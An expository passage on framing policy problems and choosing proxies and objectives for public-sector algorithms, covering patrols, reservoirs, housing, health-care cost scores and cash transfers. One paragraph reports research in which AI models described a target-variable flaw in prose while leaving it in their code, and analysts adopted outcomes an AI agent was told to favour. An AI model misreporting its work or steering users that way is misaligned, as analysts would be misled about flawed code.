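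The last recommendation is absurd if the law forbids robbery. Rittel and Webber pointed out that repealing the laws against marijuana use or car theft would reduce crime "by changing definitions". If changing the law is one of the options, the formula has to measure harm rather than recorded crimes.

The two explanations about police numbers lead to opposite ways of allocating the same patrols. Suppose a city has ten patrols and must keep at least two in each of two districts, Eastgate and Westgate. Each patrol in Eastgate would be near 30 street offences a year and make 90 minor arrests. The figures for Westgate are 10 offences and 20 arrests. If e and w are the numbers of patrols in Eastgate and Westgate, the "too few police" objective is to maximise 30e + 10w, which puts eight patrols in Eastgate and two in Westgate. The "too many police" objective is to minimise 90e + 20w, which puts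 two in Eastgate and eight in Westgate.

The first plan puts patrols near 260 offences but leads to 760 minor arrests. The second reduces the arrests to 340 but covers only 140 offences. Neither formula includes work for young people, so neither gives a reason to spend part of the patrol budget on apprenticeships.

Rittel and Webber doubted that evidence could settle which explanation is right. They imagined a city that hires more police. Arrests then rise, but so do offences, at a rate slightly below economic growth. Supporters of the hiring can count the extra arrests as success, or say that crime would have risen even more without the new officers, that criminals arrived from elsewhere or that it is too early to tell. Rittel and Webber concluded that the choice of explanation is "arbitrary in the logical sense" and that people choose the one that best fits their intentions.

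That conclusion is too strong for narrow causal claims. The city could take a set of similar streets, assign extra patrols to some of them at random, and compare the number of offences. A fair comparison would make the supporters' excuses much harder to sustain, but the city would still have to decide how many minor arrests are worth accepting to prevent one robbery.

Those choosing a measure also have to decide how broadly to define the problem. Rittel and Webber advised tackling a problem at the highest level possible, while admitting that broader problems are harder to do anything about. They observed that members of an organisation tend to see problems below their own level, so a police chief asked about the problems of the police will probably want better hardware. They also warned that computerising an administrative process may cut costs while making the organisation harder to change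 later. A successful patrol algorithm could make a police force harder to change if the force reorganised its staff and budget around it.

### Recording the argument before modelling

Rittel and Webber wanted planners to treat planning as an argument in which "an image of the problem and of the solution emerges gradually". Rittel had already designed a way to record such arguments with Werner Kunz. Their *Issues as Elements of Information Systems* (1970) described the issue-based information system, or IBIS, which people can run on paper or on a computer. For the patrols, it would work as follows:

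1. The participants name a topic, such as "street crime in Eastgate", without trying to define the problem.
2. They raise issues in the form of questions. Some ask what is true ("Has robbery increased?"), some ask what should be true ("Should the police make fewer minor arrests?"), some ask for causes ("Is unemployment behind the robberies?") and some ask about means ("Would more patrols prevent them?").
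3. Under each issue, people enter positions, which are possible answers.
4. Under each position, they enter arguments for and against it.
5. Anyone can challenge an argument by turning it into a new issue. If someone supports patrols by claiming that robbers avoid police, "Do robbers avoid police?" becomes an issue with its own positions. The group can send questions of fact to experts.
6. An issue closes when one side persuades the other or when someone with authority decides it. The losing positions and their arguments stay in the record.

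The different kinds of question help a modeller separate disputes about goals from disputes about causes. But the record can grow quickly, and participants with more time or confidence may fill most of it.

In operational research, the British name for operations research, the methods for this stage are called problem structuring methods. One of the best known is soft systems methodology, which Peter Checkland and others developed at Lancaster University. The Institute for Manufacturing's *Soft Systems Methodology* explains that the analyst begins with interviews and meetings and draws a "rich picture" of the situation. The analyst then writes several "root definitions", each describing a relevant system from one point of view, and builds a conceptual model from each.

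In a template from the course provider FutureLearn, a root definition covers who owns the system, who does the work, what they change, for whom, which worldview makes the change worthwhile and which outside limits apply. One definition for Eastgate might describe a city-owned system in which officers make streets safer for residents because their visible presence deters robbers, within a fixed police budget. Another might describe a city-owned system in which employers turn unemployed young people into apprentices, because people with prospects rarely rob, within the number of places employers offer. The change can help an analyst choose an outcome to measure, the workers a decision space and the outside limits the constraints.

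In *Soft Systems Methodology*, Checkland and Poulter (2010) use these models to raise questions about the real situation, not to describe it. The participants compare the models with what happens in practice and look for changes that are both "arguably desirable" and "culturally feasible" for the people involved. The police and the youth workers might both accept a trial of apprenticeships without agreeing on why people commit robbery.

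A recent review, *Dealing with complexity*, reports that problem structuring methods are well established in Europe but less recognised in the United States. These methods bring disagreements into the open before anyone builds a model, though their wide use does not show that they lead to better objectives. Shen, Cabrera and colleagues (2020), in *Public(s)-in-the-Loop*, similarly recommend exposing competing interests in COMPAS, the criminal risk score, before anyone picks a measure of fairness. Decision-makers may care most about accuracy, and defendants about false alarms. Shen and colleagues accept that deliberation may not end in agreement.

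The analyst can distort the record whichever method an agency uses. Braun warns that someone who searches interviews for a fixed list of frames may only confirm what researchers already knew. *Approaches to policy framing* (Dodge and Metze, 2024), a review of 68 articles, describes a related divide between scholars who treat a frame as a stable structure and those who study framing as something people do together. A modeller needs a stable version of each frame to write a formula, but should use the participants' own words and date it, because their views may change as they talk.

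### Four ways to score the same reservoirs

People who agree on their goals can still translate them into formulas that lead to very different decisions. *Rival framings* (Quinn, Reed and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this for the Red River basin in Vietnam, where the four largest reservoirs have to provide hydropower, water for farming and flood protection for Hanoi. Keeping the reservoirs full generates more electricity and stores water for the dry season, but leaves less room to catch monsoon floods before they reach the city, whose dikes are 13.4 metres high.

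The algorithm searched for operating policies, which are rules that set how much water to release from each reservoir based on the amount of water in each one, the total inflow and the day of the year. Each policy had 176 adjustable numbers. The algorithm was evolutionary, meaning that it repeatedly varied and combined the best policies found so far, and it tested them on artificial river flows. Because the goals conflict, it returned many policies that together approximate the Pareto frontier, the set of options in which no goal can be served better without serving another worse.

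Quinn and colleagues ran the search with four formulations of the objectives:

| Formulation | Simulated flows | Hydropower and water shortages | Flooding at Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 50 runs of 20 years | Average over each run, then the worst run | Average penalty over each run, then the worst run |
| Worst first percentile | 1,000 runs of 1 year | A 1-in-100 bad year | Peak level in a 1-in-100 year, with a limit at the height of the dikes, and a 1-in-100 recovery time |
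| Expected value | 1,000 runs of 1 year | The average year | The same peak level and limit, and average recovery time |
| Expected value and variability | 1,000 runs of 1 year | The average year, plus how much hydropower varies between years | As for expected value |

Recovery time is how long the water stays above 6 metres, the first alarm level. The worst-case formulation reflected the agriculture ministry's wish for cautious policies, especially on flooding. Its flood penalty was zero up to 6 metres, rose gently to 11.25 metres and then climbed very steeply. If z is the water level at Hanoi and F(z) is the penalty, the two main flood scores, both of which the algorithm made as low as it could, were:

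- Worst case: the maximum, over all runs, of the average daily F(z)
- Worst first percentile: the 99th percentile, over all runs, of the highest daily value of z − 11.25, counting negative values as zero

The worst-case score is taken from the worst run, but each run is first averaged over 20 years, so the score is less strict than it looks. Twenty years with a penalty of 5 each have the same average as nineteen years with no penalty and one year with a penalty of 100. A policy could therefore score well despite an occasional disaster if the other years were dry enough.

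Quinn and colleagues tested every policy on 100 times as many simulated flows and scored it on the objectives of all four formulations. The worst-case formulation was supposed to be the most cautious about floods, but several of its policies failed to protect Hanoi from the 100-year flood, which has a 1% chance of happening in any year. Those policies did well on hydropower under every formulation, so the worst-case formulation had favoured electricity over flood protection.

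The percentile policies kept the 100-year flood below the top of the dikes under both the original and the new flows. They also had low flood damages by the worst-case formula, but they produced less hydropower. The two expected-value formulations used the same measure of peak level, but their policies did worse on it under the new flows, which suggests that the search had fitted them too closely to the original flows.

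The policies also used the reservoirs differently. Quinn and colleagues compared two compromise policies, each chosen to balance the goals within its own formulation. Under the worst-case compromise, the reservoirs held back most of the early monsoon water to generate power. When the larger ones filled up, they had to release water quickly, even though the smaller ones still had room. Under the percentile compromise, the reservoirs released water as they filled. The river at Hanoi passed 11.25 metres less often, but it usually rose to about 6 metres and levelled off, which put pressure on the dikes for longer.

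People choosing only among the worst-case policies could have picked a compromise that looked sensible without knowing how poorly it protected the city. Asking them about their goals would not have been enough to prevent this, because nobody could easily tell in advance which formula correctly expressed their caution.

These results come from simulations that assumed a stable climate, and the framings were rivals in a narrower sense than Schön and Rein's. All four formulations had the same dams, dikes and three goals, and none included moving people away from the river. Everyone also wanted to keep Hanoi from flooding, so a test could show that a formula was bad, as with Hitch's convoys. With the Eastgate patrols, scoring each plan on the other side's formula shows what each side would lose, but not that either formula is wrong.

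Later work varied other assumptions. *Exploring how changing monsoonal dynamics and human pressures challenge multireservoir management* (Quinn, Reed and colleagues, 2018) found that a stronger monsoon and greater variation between years made the trade-offs worse. A conference abstract, *How should epistemic uncertainty in modelling water resources management problems shape evaluations*, extended rival framings to how the model itself is built, such as which evaporation formula it uses or whether it treats several reservoirs as one. It suggested that water companies hesitate to use optimisation tools partly because they doubt that the models represent reality.

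The choice of software can also limit the framings. Quinn and colleagues explain that traditional methods cannot average one goal while taking the worst case of another, so an analyst who chose the method first would have had to drop some formulas. *A state-of-the-art review of optimal reservoir control for managing conflicting demands* (Giuliani, Lamontagne and colleagues, 2021) likewise concludes that simulation-based methods make realistic formulations easier. The four Red River searches took about 2.1 million hours of processor time, but comparing a few formulas for ten housing applicants would take seconds.

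### One finding about police bias, six uses

New framings keep appearing after a model is made public. In 2022, researchers at the University of Chicago published an algorithm that predicts where in the city crime is most likely. They also reported a bias in law enforcement: when crime rose in wealthier areas, arrests there rose too, while arrests in poorer areas fell without a matching fall in crime. They suggested reallocating patrols according to need.

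For *Evidence of What, for Whom?*, Ziosi and Pruss (2024) interviewed 18 people, most from the Chicago area, about this kind of bias. Seven worked for community organisations, six were researchers and five came from the public sector. No police department had deployed the algorithm, so the interviews show how people interpreted a published tool rather than how they reacted to its use.

Ziosi and Pruss found six uses for evidence of bias. Some people wanted to reform how patrols are allocated. Others used the evidence to reaffirm current policing, including an officer who said of mostly Black and Latino areas, "We're there because the data says that's where we need to be." Some rejected predictive policing altogether. Some wanted to reveal what the police do, and one group of researchers had built a model from residents' complaints to detect patterns of misconduct. Many people in community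 organisations wanted to reframe crime as a result of segregation and lack of investment, and to repair the communities it affects.

Each use would change the modeller's task. Reform would require a formula that compares patrols with need, while under the officer's view crime forecasts would still determine where patrols go. The misconduct researchers changed the target from crime to police behaviour. Someone who wants investment in neighbourhoods needs a model that chooses among different options, and someone who rejects predictive policing does not want a patrol algorithm at all.

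The interviewees did not divide into clear groups. One of the algorithm's developers opposed using it directly to allocate patrols. An officer who valued police presence worried that the technology would keep officers at their desks. The word "overpoliced" also had two meanings. The developers' paper associated a greater police presence with the advantages of wealthy areas, while people from community organisations and the public sector usually applied the word to poor ones.

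The study had only 18 interviewees, many found through referrals, so it cannot show how common each view is in Chicago. Ziosi and Pruss also openly oppose such tools. Since they interviewed people only once, they recorded differences between people rather than changes in framing over time, which can be seen only by comparison with an earlier record.

### What the modeller should record

For each framing, the modeller can record who holds it, the date and Entman's four parts in the holders' own words. The record should also give the geographical scale, the meaning of disputed terms such as "overpoliced", and the decision space, objective and constraints that would follow from the framing. It helps to ask the holders what evidence would change their minds. If they can name some, part of the dispute may be about causes, and research could narrow it.

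The record should also include the reason for choosing the problem. When Ziosi and Pruss asked one of the Chicago developers why the team had worked on crime, the developer replied, "No particular reason." The team had wanted an important problem to test a general algorithm on, and there was plenty of crime data. A reader who knows this will not mistake the choice of topic for a judgement that Chicago needed better crime forecasts.

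Once the agency has chosen an objective, the modeller should record who chose it and why, and keep scoring the algorithm's decisions on the rejected objectives. In Eastgate, the city would publish the number of minor arrests each year even if it had chosen to maximise the number of offences near a patrol. If residents later came to care more about arrests, the city would already have the figures.

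The modeller should add a dated entry whenever someone proposes a new option, uses the results for a new purpose or gives a term a different meaning. Some people will object only when they see how a formula would affect them, as happened with Boston's school timetable. Comparing entries can show whether people have learned new facts, changed their priorities or started discussing a different problem.

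The record will still omit people who were never asked or who refused to take part. One of Ziosi and Pruss's interviewees, who works with people returning from prison, would not refer the researchers to anyone else because academics had so often taken the community's expertise and never come back. Ziosi and Pruss did not pay their interviewees. An agency that wants a fuller record should pay people for their time, let them correct their entries and tell them which objective it chose.

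## Choosing a measurable outcome to stand for the goal

Suppose the council with three supported flats has listened to the rival framings and decided that the flats should go to the applicants who need them most. Before an algorithm can rank applicants by need, somebody has to choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands for need. Data scientists call this work problem formulation, which means translating a practical goal into a question that can be answered with data.

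A few reasonable decisions can produce a proxy that differs greatly from the goal. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, followed a project at a company that sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan. Managers wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them. They agreed that a good lead was someone a dealer would finance, but few dealers shared their lending decisions. The team turned to credit scores, which it had for only about 10% of leads, and only as ranges. Market research suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of getting a loan, so the team tried to predict who scored above 500. The models did little better than chance for people close to 500, and the company halted the project.

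Each substitution changed who would benefit. Matching people to dealers would have given nearly everyone a chance with some dealer, but also reproduced the dealers' existing preferences. The 500 cutoff would have excluded people dealers had financed before, though it might have led dealers to consider customers they usually ignored. Passi and Barocas think it is far from obvious which version is fairer. The staff never discussed this question, and chose largely based on the data they had and the cost of getting more.

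### The judgement at each step

For the flats, the steps might run as follows.

| Step | The council's choice | The judgement in it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | House the people who need it most | Need matters more than time on the waiting list |
| Construct | Need means a long time without a home | Duration matters more than danger |
| Measure | Nights recorded by shelters | Nights in a car or on a friend's sofa do not count |
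| Target variable | Nights in shelter over the next 12 months | Later harm does not count |
| Threshold | 180 nights or more | 179 nights is no problem, and 365 is no worse than 180 |

A construct is an idea that nobody can observe directly, such as need or a teacher's effectiveness. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many harms blamed on algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and how it is measured. Even monthly income can be measured badly. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system added up the wages that reached a claimant's account in a one-month window. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could lose benefits because they appeared to earn £2,000 a month.

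Thresholds are part of the objective function, though they look like technical details. Germany counts people as long-term unemployed after 12 months, and employment services try to help those likely to reach that point. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) defines the value of a decision about one jobseeker as a · 1{y ≥ t}. Here a is 1 if the person gets a place on a programme, y is how long they would be unemployed, t is the threshold, and 1{y ≥ t} is 1 when y is at least t and 0 otherwise. Helping someone who faces 11 months without work therefore has a value of 0, and helping someone who faces 12 months has the same value as helping someone who faces 24. About 15% of the German cases in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) passed the 12-month threshold, and some countries use a different one.

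### Three targets for the same ten applicants

Suppose the council can predict three things about each of its ten applicants over the next year. The example uses invented figures and leaves out the wheelchair rule. Bold type marks the three highest figures in each column.

| Applicant | Situation | Nights in shelter | Chance of death | Public cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Has lived in a shelter for years | **310** | 2% | £14,000 |
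| B | Sleeps rough, has heart failure, avoids hospitals | 10 | **12%** | £6,000 |
| C | Young and often in jail | 60 | 2% | **£71,000** |
| D | Has kidney failure and is often in hospital | 120 | **11%** | **£95,000** |
| E | Lives in a family shelter with two children | **240** | 1% | £22,000 |
| F | Older, with diabetes | 190 | 6% | £18,000 |
| G | Uses heroin and sleeps in a car | 20 | **9%** | £16,000 |
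| H | Lost a job last month | 25 | 1% | £3,000 |
| I | Moves between a shelter and psychiatric wards | **220** | 4% | **£64,000** |
| J | Sleeps on friends' sofas | 5 | 1% | £2,000 |

Ranking by shelter use houses A, E and I. Ranking by risk of death houses B, D and G, none of whom is on the first list. Ranking by cost houses C, D and I, one person from each of the other lists plus C. Seven of the ten applicants get a flat under at least one target, but nobody gets one under all three. Two lists of three drawn at random from ten people would share 0.9 people on average, so these lists overlap about as little as unrelated ones would. Real lists would probably overlap more, since sick people tend to cost more. An agency can count the overlap before it chooses a target.

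The three people with the most predicted shelter nights account for 770 nights and 0.07 expected deaths, while the three at greatest risk of dying account for 150 nights and 0.32 expected deaths. These figures don't show how many of those nights or deaths a flat would prevent, which depends on its treatment effect. B is the most likely to die but ranks eighth on cost, because he avoids hospitals and so costs the public very little.

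American agencies and researchers have used or proposed two of these targets. *Prioritizing Homeless Assistance Using Predictive Algorithms*, by Toros and Flaming, used the records of 57,259 people in Santa Clara County, California, to predict who would cost public services most. Economic Roundtable's *Model Based Triage of Permanent Supportive Housing* (2018) defends this target on the grounds that housing the people who cost the most frees money for everyone else. A report by Economic Roundtable (2016) recommended its tool for finding people "in greatest distress" who would also be the most frequent users of services. C and B show how much those two groups can differ. According to Economic Roundtable, one of the two main routes to a high predicted cost was through the criminal justice system, and this route was more typical of younger people.

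Since August 2020, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a tool that helps staff decide who gets priority for housing. The tool originally predicted psychiatric hospital stays, four or more emergency visits, and jail bookings, but not homelessness itself. A would probably have scored low on all three. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026) describes an update that added a fourth outcome, any use of a shelter or contact with street outreach workers in the following 12 months.

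Researchers at the same department have proposed predicting prolonged homelessness instead. In *Predicting and Reducing Homelessness in Allegheny County*, Díaz, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found that half of shelter stays end within about two weeks, while 20% of users take up 64% of bed-days. About 12.5% of people entering a shelter go on to prolonged homelessness. Among the 1% whom their model ranks highest, 41.1% do, but that group includes only 3.3% of all the people who will experience prolonged homelessness. They estimate that housing the people their model identifies would prevent 2.4 times as many long stays per home as the current system does.

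That estimate matters much more to a council that defines need as A's problem than to one that defines it as B's. The model scores people when they first enter a shelter, so it cannot identify someone who never goes to one. Relying on past records can also favour people whom services already know. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) includes a study of tenants in which the best single predictor of future homelessness was the number of days since the last recorded spell.

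### The health-care algorithm that predicted cost

The best-known case of a badly chosen target comes from American hospitals. High-risk care management programmes give patients with complex illnesses extra nurses and appointments, and hospitals use commercial algorithms to decide whom to consider. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one widely used algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients whose scores were in the top 3% for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th percentile.

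The algorithm used each patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict their total medical costs in the next. It did this about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the scores with diagnoses and laboratory tests. At the cut-off for automatic identification, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions, which Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to barriers such as transport and childcare, and to distrust and discrimination in the health system. The algorithm therefore predicted costs accurately but underestimated how ill Black patients were relative to White patients. In a simulation that replaced healthier White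 patients with sicker Black patients until the gap in illness closed, the Black share of the top 3% rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new algorithms on the same kind of data, changing only the target. Each row shows the patients one algorithm placed in the top 3%.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
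| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The first two columns change modestly, while the proportion of Black patients nearly doubles. A developer who looked only at predictive accuracy could easily have treated the targets as interchangeable. Doctors who saw the scores corrected only a little of the bias, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black.

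The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Replacing cost with an index that combined health and cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The manufacturer and researchers then began work on a better version.

The finding has since influenced research and politics. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (2023) reports that in 2020 Congress asked a federal agency to review health algorithms that use race and ethnicity. A ban on race as an input would not have applied to this algorithm, however. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) describes a later method that compares possible targets using a small sample. Its developers tested it on 1,024 patients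 from the cost case, 3% of the available data. DHInsights' *NAACP releases blueprint to tackle bias in healthcare AI* (2026) reports that the NAACP wants equity audits and a community veto over such systems.

### Why a dispute about need is harder to correct

The manufacturer could correct its error because the people involved agreed on the score's purpose, which was to help hospitals find patients with complex health needs. Hospital records held diagnoses and blood tests that anyone could use to check the scores, and nobody had to compromise their values to accept the result.

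Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable choice because the programme was partly meant to save money. But they argue that such programmes mainly prevent medical crises, so even a hospital concerned with spending might do better to predict avoidable cost. Their preferred measure, a plain count of chronic conditions, also involves judgements, since it gives arthritis the same weight as kidney failure.

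A nurse, a shelter manager and a treasurer could accept every figure in the table and still disagree about how to rank the ten applicants. The nurse defines need as danger, the manager as time without a home, and the treasurer as demand on services. Each would check the ranking against a different column, so no shared test could expose an error.

Jacobs and Wallach find the same kind of dispute over COMPAS. Its critics wanted equal error rates for Black and White defendants, while its maker wanted a high score to mean the same risk for both. Jacobs and Wallach object that arguing in mathematical terms hid this choice of values from the people it affected. They accept measuring a contested idea before everyone agrees on what it means, as long as the developer says which meaning the measure uses.

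### How an optimised proxy drifts

Even a good proxy can get worse once an agency starts to optimise it. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target.

Part of the problem is statistical and arises even if nobody changes their behaviour. Suppose an applicant's score is p = g + e, where g is true need and e is error, both measured from the average. Choosing the applicants with the highest scores favours people with high need, but also people with high error. If g and e are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread, the average need of people with score p is p/2. Applicants who score 20 points above average are, as a group, only 10 points above average in need. Searching harder for high scores selects larger errors along with greater need.

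People also change their behaviour in response to the measure. To count as chronically homeless under US federal rules, a person must have been homeless continuously for at least a year or repeatedly over several years. Because scarce homes go to people who have been homeless longest, Díaz and colleagues write that the system "effectively rewards staying homeless". Someone who spends a month on a friend's sofa may lose their place in the queue. Jacobs and Wallach describe a similar problem in American schools, where districts judged teachers by changes in pupils' test scores. Schools manipulated their scores, and teachers taught to the test instead of teaching a broader curriculum.

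Recorded behaviour can also change for unrelated reasons. Early in the pandemic, Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2020) warned that jail bookings and emergency visits had fallen, which would lower some of the figures its housing model relied on even though people had not become less vulnerable.

A formula can lead people to neglect the goals it leaves out. In *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) report on an eight-month study of a child-welfare agency in the American Midwest. They warn that algorithms in this field focus on reducing risk, which draws attention away from families' strengths and from improving children's lives. If the council judged its staff by shelter nights, the staff would have little reason to spend an afternoon finding E a flat near her children's school.

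### Outcomes that earlier help has changed

Past decisions can distort a target variable before anyone optimises it. Suppose caseworkers used to give intensive support to the applicants they worried about most, and many of them then stayed out of shelters. The records would make similar applicants look safe, and a model trained on them could recommend withholding the support that had kept the earlier applicants safe. The council wants to know what would happen to applicants without a flat. One remedy is to train the model only on people who received no help, which works if the records include everything that affected both who got help and how they fared.

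Analysts increasingly ask AI models to write this kind of code. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on prediction tasks in child welfare, health care and job training, using 9,240 responses. When the request gave no hint about the problem, the six older models never handled it correctly in child welfare or health care. The five newer models handled it correctly in 23% of child-welfare responses, 2% of health-care responses and 78% of job-training responses. Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did best on job training because their training data included research on the well-known dataset used for that task.

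The newer models avoided this problem when given a plain description of how help affects outcomes and how the agency would use the predictions, writing suitable code in 1,345 of 1,350 responses. Without a hint, 57% of their child-welfare responses mentioned the problem in the explanation but left it in the code, so an analyst who read only the explanation could miss that the code was still flawed. Zhang and Coston also cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been told to favour. An agency should therefore write down its target before asking a model for help.

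### Checks on a proposed proxy

Most of the checks below adapt Jacobs and Wallach's tests of validity (whether a measure captures what it should). The comparison of rival targets follows a suggestion in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023). The last column lists problems the council might find with shelter nights.

| Check | What to do | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Measure the same people again when their situation has not changed | A shelter closes for repairs and everyone's nights fall |
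| Coverage | Ask applicants and outreach workers what the measure misses | It misses people in cars and on sofas |
| Agreement | Compare it with a trusted measure from a different source | A nurse rates B as the most urgent case |
| Group differences | Compare the health of different groups with the same score | Women who avoid mixed shelters are in more danger than their scores suggest |
| Prediction | See whether it predicts related outcomes outside the formula | It says little about who will be admitted to hospital |
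| Rival targets | Rank the same people by each plausible target | The lists share almost nobody |
| Incentives | Ask how applicants or staff could raise a score | People stay in a shelter to keep their place |

Instability alone can be enough to reject a measure. Jacobs and Wallach cite an experienced New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, although his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. Agreement between two measures is weaker evidence that they are valid when both share a flaw. Two crime scores based on arrests will tend to agree, even if police arrest some groups more readily than others.

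If the council finds that its measure misses people whom everyone considers needy, it can change the measure. If the rival lists differ because people mean different things by need, the council has to choose a meaning and publish it. It should also keep one measure out of the formula and collect it separately, for example by paying a nurse to visit a random sample of rejected applicants each year. Falling shelter use would be poor evidence of success if the nurse found more people like B sleeping outside.

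## Targeting help when causes are disputed

Once the council has chosen a target variable, a model can predict who will do badly, but that prediction does not by itself show who would benefit from a flat, a grant or a support worker. One person may lose a tenancy however much support the council provides, while another may need only two months' rent to stay housed for good.

Statisticians express the difference by giving each person two possible outcomes. Let x stand for what the council knows about a person, such as age and housing history. Y(0) is 1 if the person would be homeless in a year's time without help and 0 if not, and Y(1) is the same outcome with help. Writing E[… | x] for the average among people with characteristics x gives two quantities:

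- **Risk without help**, E[Y(0) | x], is the share of these people who would be homeless if nobody helped them.
- **The treatment effect**, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | x], is the change in that share if they all received help.

If 60% of a group would be homeless without help and 35% with it, the treatment effect is −25 percentage points. Y records a bad outcome, so a negative effect is an improvement. Here, help prevents 25 cases of homelessness for every 100 people who receive it.

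Nobody can observe what happens to the same person both with and without help. The council can estimate risk from suitable records of people who received no help. To estimate the treatment effect, it has to compare people who received help with similar people who did not, and the most reliable way to make the two groups similar is to choose who gets help by lot. Help cannot prevent more cases than would have occurred without it, so the benefit cannot be large where risk is low, though it may also be small where risk is high.

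### Two rules for the same 200 places

Suppose the council has 200 places on a programme of rent support and home visits, and four groups of 100 people who could use them. The figures in the table are invented.

| Group | Homeless without help | Homeless with help | Cases prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated evictions | 80 | 74 | 6 |
| Leaving hospital with no home | 60 | 35 | 25 |
| Behind on rent after losing a job | 40 | 10 | 30 |
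| Staying with relatives | 10 | 8 | 2 |

If the council ranks people by risk, the places go to people with repeated evictions and people leaving hospital, and the programme prevents 31 cases of homelessness. If it ranks them by treatment effect, the half of the places that went to people with repeated evictions go to people behind on rent instead, and the programme prevents 55 cases for the same money.

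A councillor could accept every figure and still want to help the people with repeated evictions first, because they are in the most danger and another year outside may harm them most. To prioritise them over the people behind on rent, the councillor has to think that preventing one case among them is worth preventing at least five in the other group (30 ÷ 6). Some people would reject that rate, and they can't resolve the disagreement with those who accept it by studying the programme.

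A caseworker might dispute the figures. In her experience, rent support only postpones eviction for people without a job, while regular visits do keep people with repeated evictions housed. She would put the cases prevented at 36, 20, 10 and 2, from the top row to the bottom. This is a disagreement about what works, for whom and for how long, and a good trial could resolve it. If she were right, ranking by risk and ranking by treatment effect would pick the same 200 people. The councillors would still disagree about whether to favour the worst off or those who gain most, but this would no longer affect the decision. If the original figures were right, the councillors would have to settle that disagreement.

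### Cash for the poorest or for those who gain most

The best-documented example of this choice comes from western Kenya. *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2022) uses an experiment in 653 villages by GiveDirectly, a charity that Niehaus co-founded. In villages chosen at random, every household with a thatched roof rather than a metal one got about $1,000, three-quarters of an average household's annual spending, in three payments over eight months. Surveyors visited households between 9 and 31 months after the scheduled start.

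The analysis covers 4,749 eligible households in villages with and without cash transfers. Haushofer and colleagues used a machine-learning method called a generalised random forest to predict how poor each household would be without the transfer and how much it would gain from it. The predictions drew on 16 facts recorded beforehand, such as household size and livestock. To avoid mistaking noise for a pattern, the researchers classified each household with a model trained without that household's results. They then compared the half of households with the lowest predicted living standards and the half with the largest predicted gains. For consumption, only 26% of the poorest half were also in the half with the largest gains.

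The table shows the outcomes for each half, in dollars adjusted for local prices. Higher values are better here, so a low value without the transfer means deprivation and a positive effect is a benefit.

| | Poorest half | Half with largest predicted gains |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption per person without the transfer | 503 | 911 |
| Effect on household consumption | 247 | 405 |
| Assets per person without the transfer | 53 | 336 |
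| Effect on household assets | 154 | 188 |
| Income per person without the transfer | 170 | 323 |
| Effect on household income | 79 | 94 |

Chance could easily explain the differences in effect for assets and income. Haushofer and colleagues tested whether the money had the same effect on everyone, and could clearly reject this only for consumption. Even there, their preferred 95% confidence interval for the gap between the two halves runs from 268 in favour of the high-gain half to 31 in favour of the poorest half.

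To decide which half to help, Haushofer and colleagues added up the value of every household's outcome, using the function W(y) = (1 − e^(−αy))/α. Here α controls how quickly an extra dollar loses value as a household gets richer. When α is 0, a dollar counts the same for everyone, and a higher α favours the poor. Experiments in Nairobi had put people's own α at about 0.001 on average. Haushofer and colleagues found that the high-gain half remained the better choice until α reached about 0.012 for consumption and assets and 0.010 for income. In the version the *American Economic Review* published in 2025, they conclude that targeting by deprivation alone is unattractive unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive".

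The averages in the table leave more room for disagreement. The high-gain half gained 1.64 times as much consumption as the poorest half. Someone who thinks a dollar is worth twice as much to a person with half as much to spend would value it 1.81 times as highly in the poorest half as in the high-gain half (911 ÷ 503), and so would choose to help the poorest. Haushofer and colleagues scored households individually, so a calculation from averages cannot reproduce their analysis, but a preference this strong is hardly extreme. The effects on assets and income differ by only about a fifth and may not differ at all. If everybody gains the same amount, helping the poorest does not reduce total gains.

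Household size was by far the most important predictor of both poverty and gains. Larger households were less poor without the grant and also gained more from it, perhaps because they could spare someone to start a business. Households headed by widows, or with few adults of working age, tended to gain less. Haushofer and colleagues warn that a rule based on gains may deepen existing inequalities, and suggest that people who benefit little from a single grant might need longer support or a different kind of help. Adding those options would change the decision space, which had been limited to one grant or nothing for each household.

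The best way to target help also depends on the outcome chosen. On an index of food security, which included measures such as skipped meals, the poorest half gained as much as the half with the largest predicted gains. In Rwanda, *Cash versus Kind* (2021) compared cash with a child nutrition programme and looked for the households that would do better with each. Which programme was better for a household on one outcome had little to do with which was better on another. Targeting by expected benefit looked promising for an agency with a narrow objective, but offered only modest gains on broad measures of welfare.

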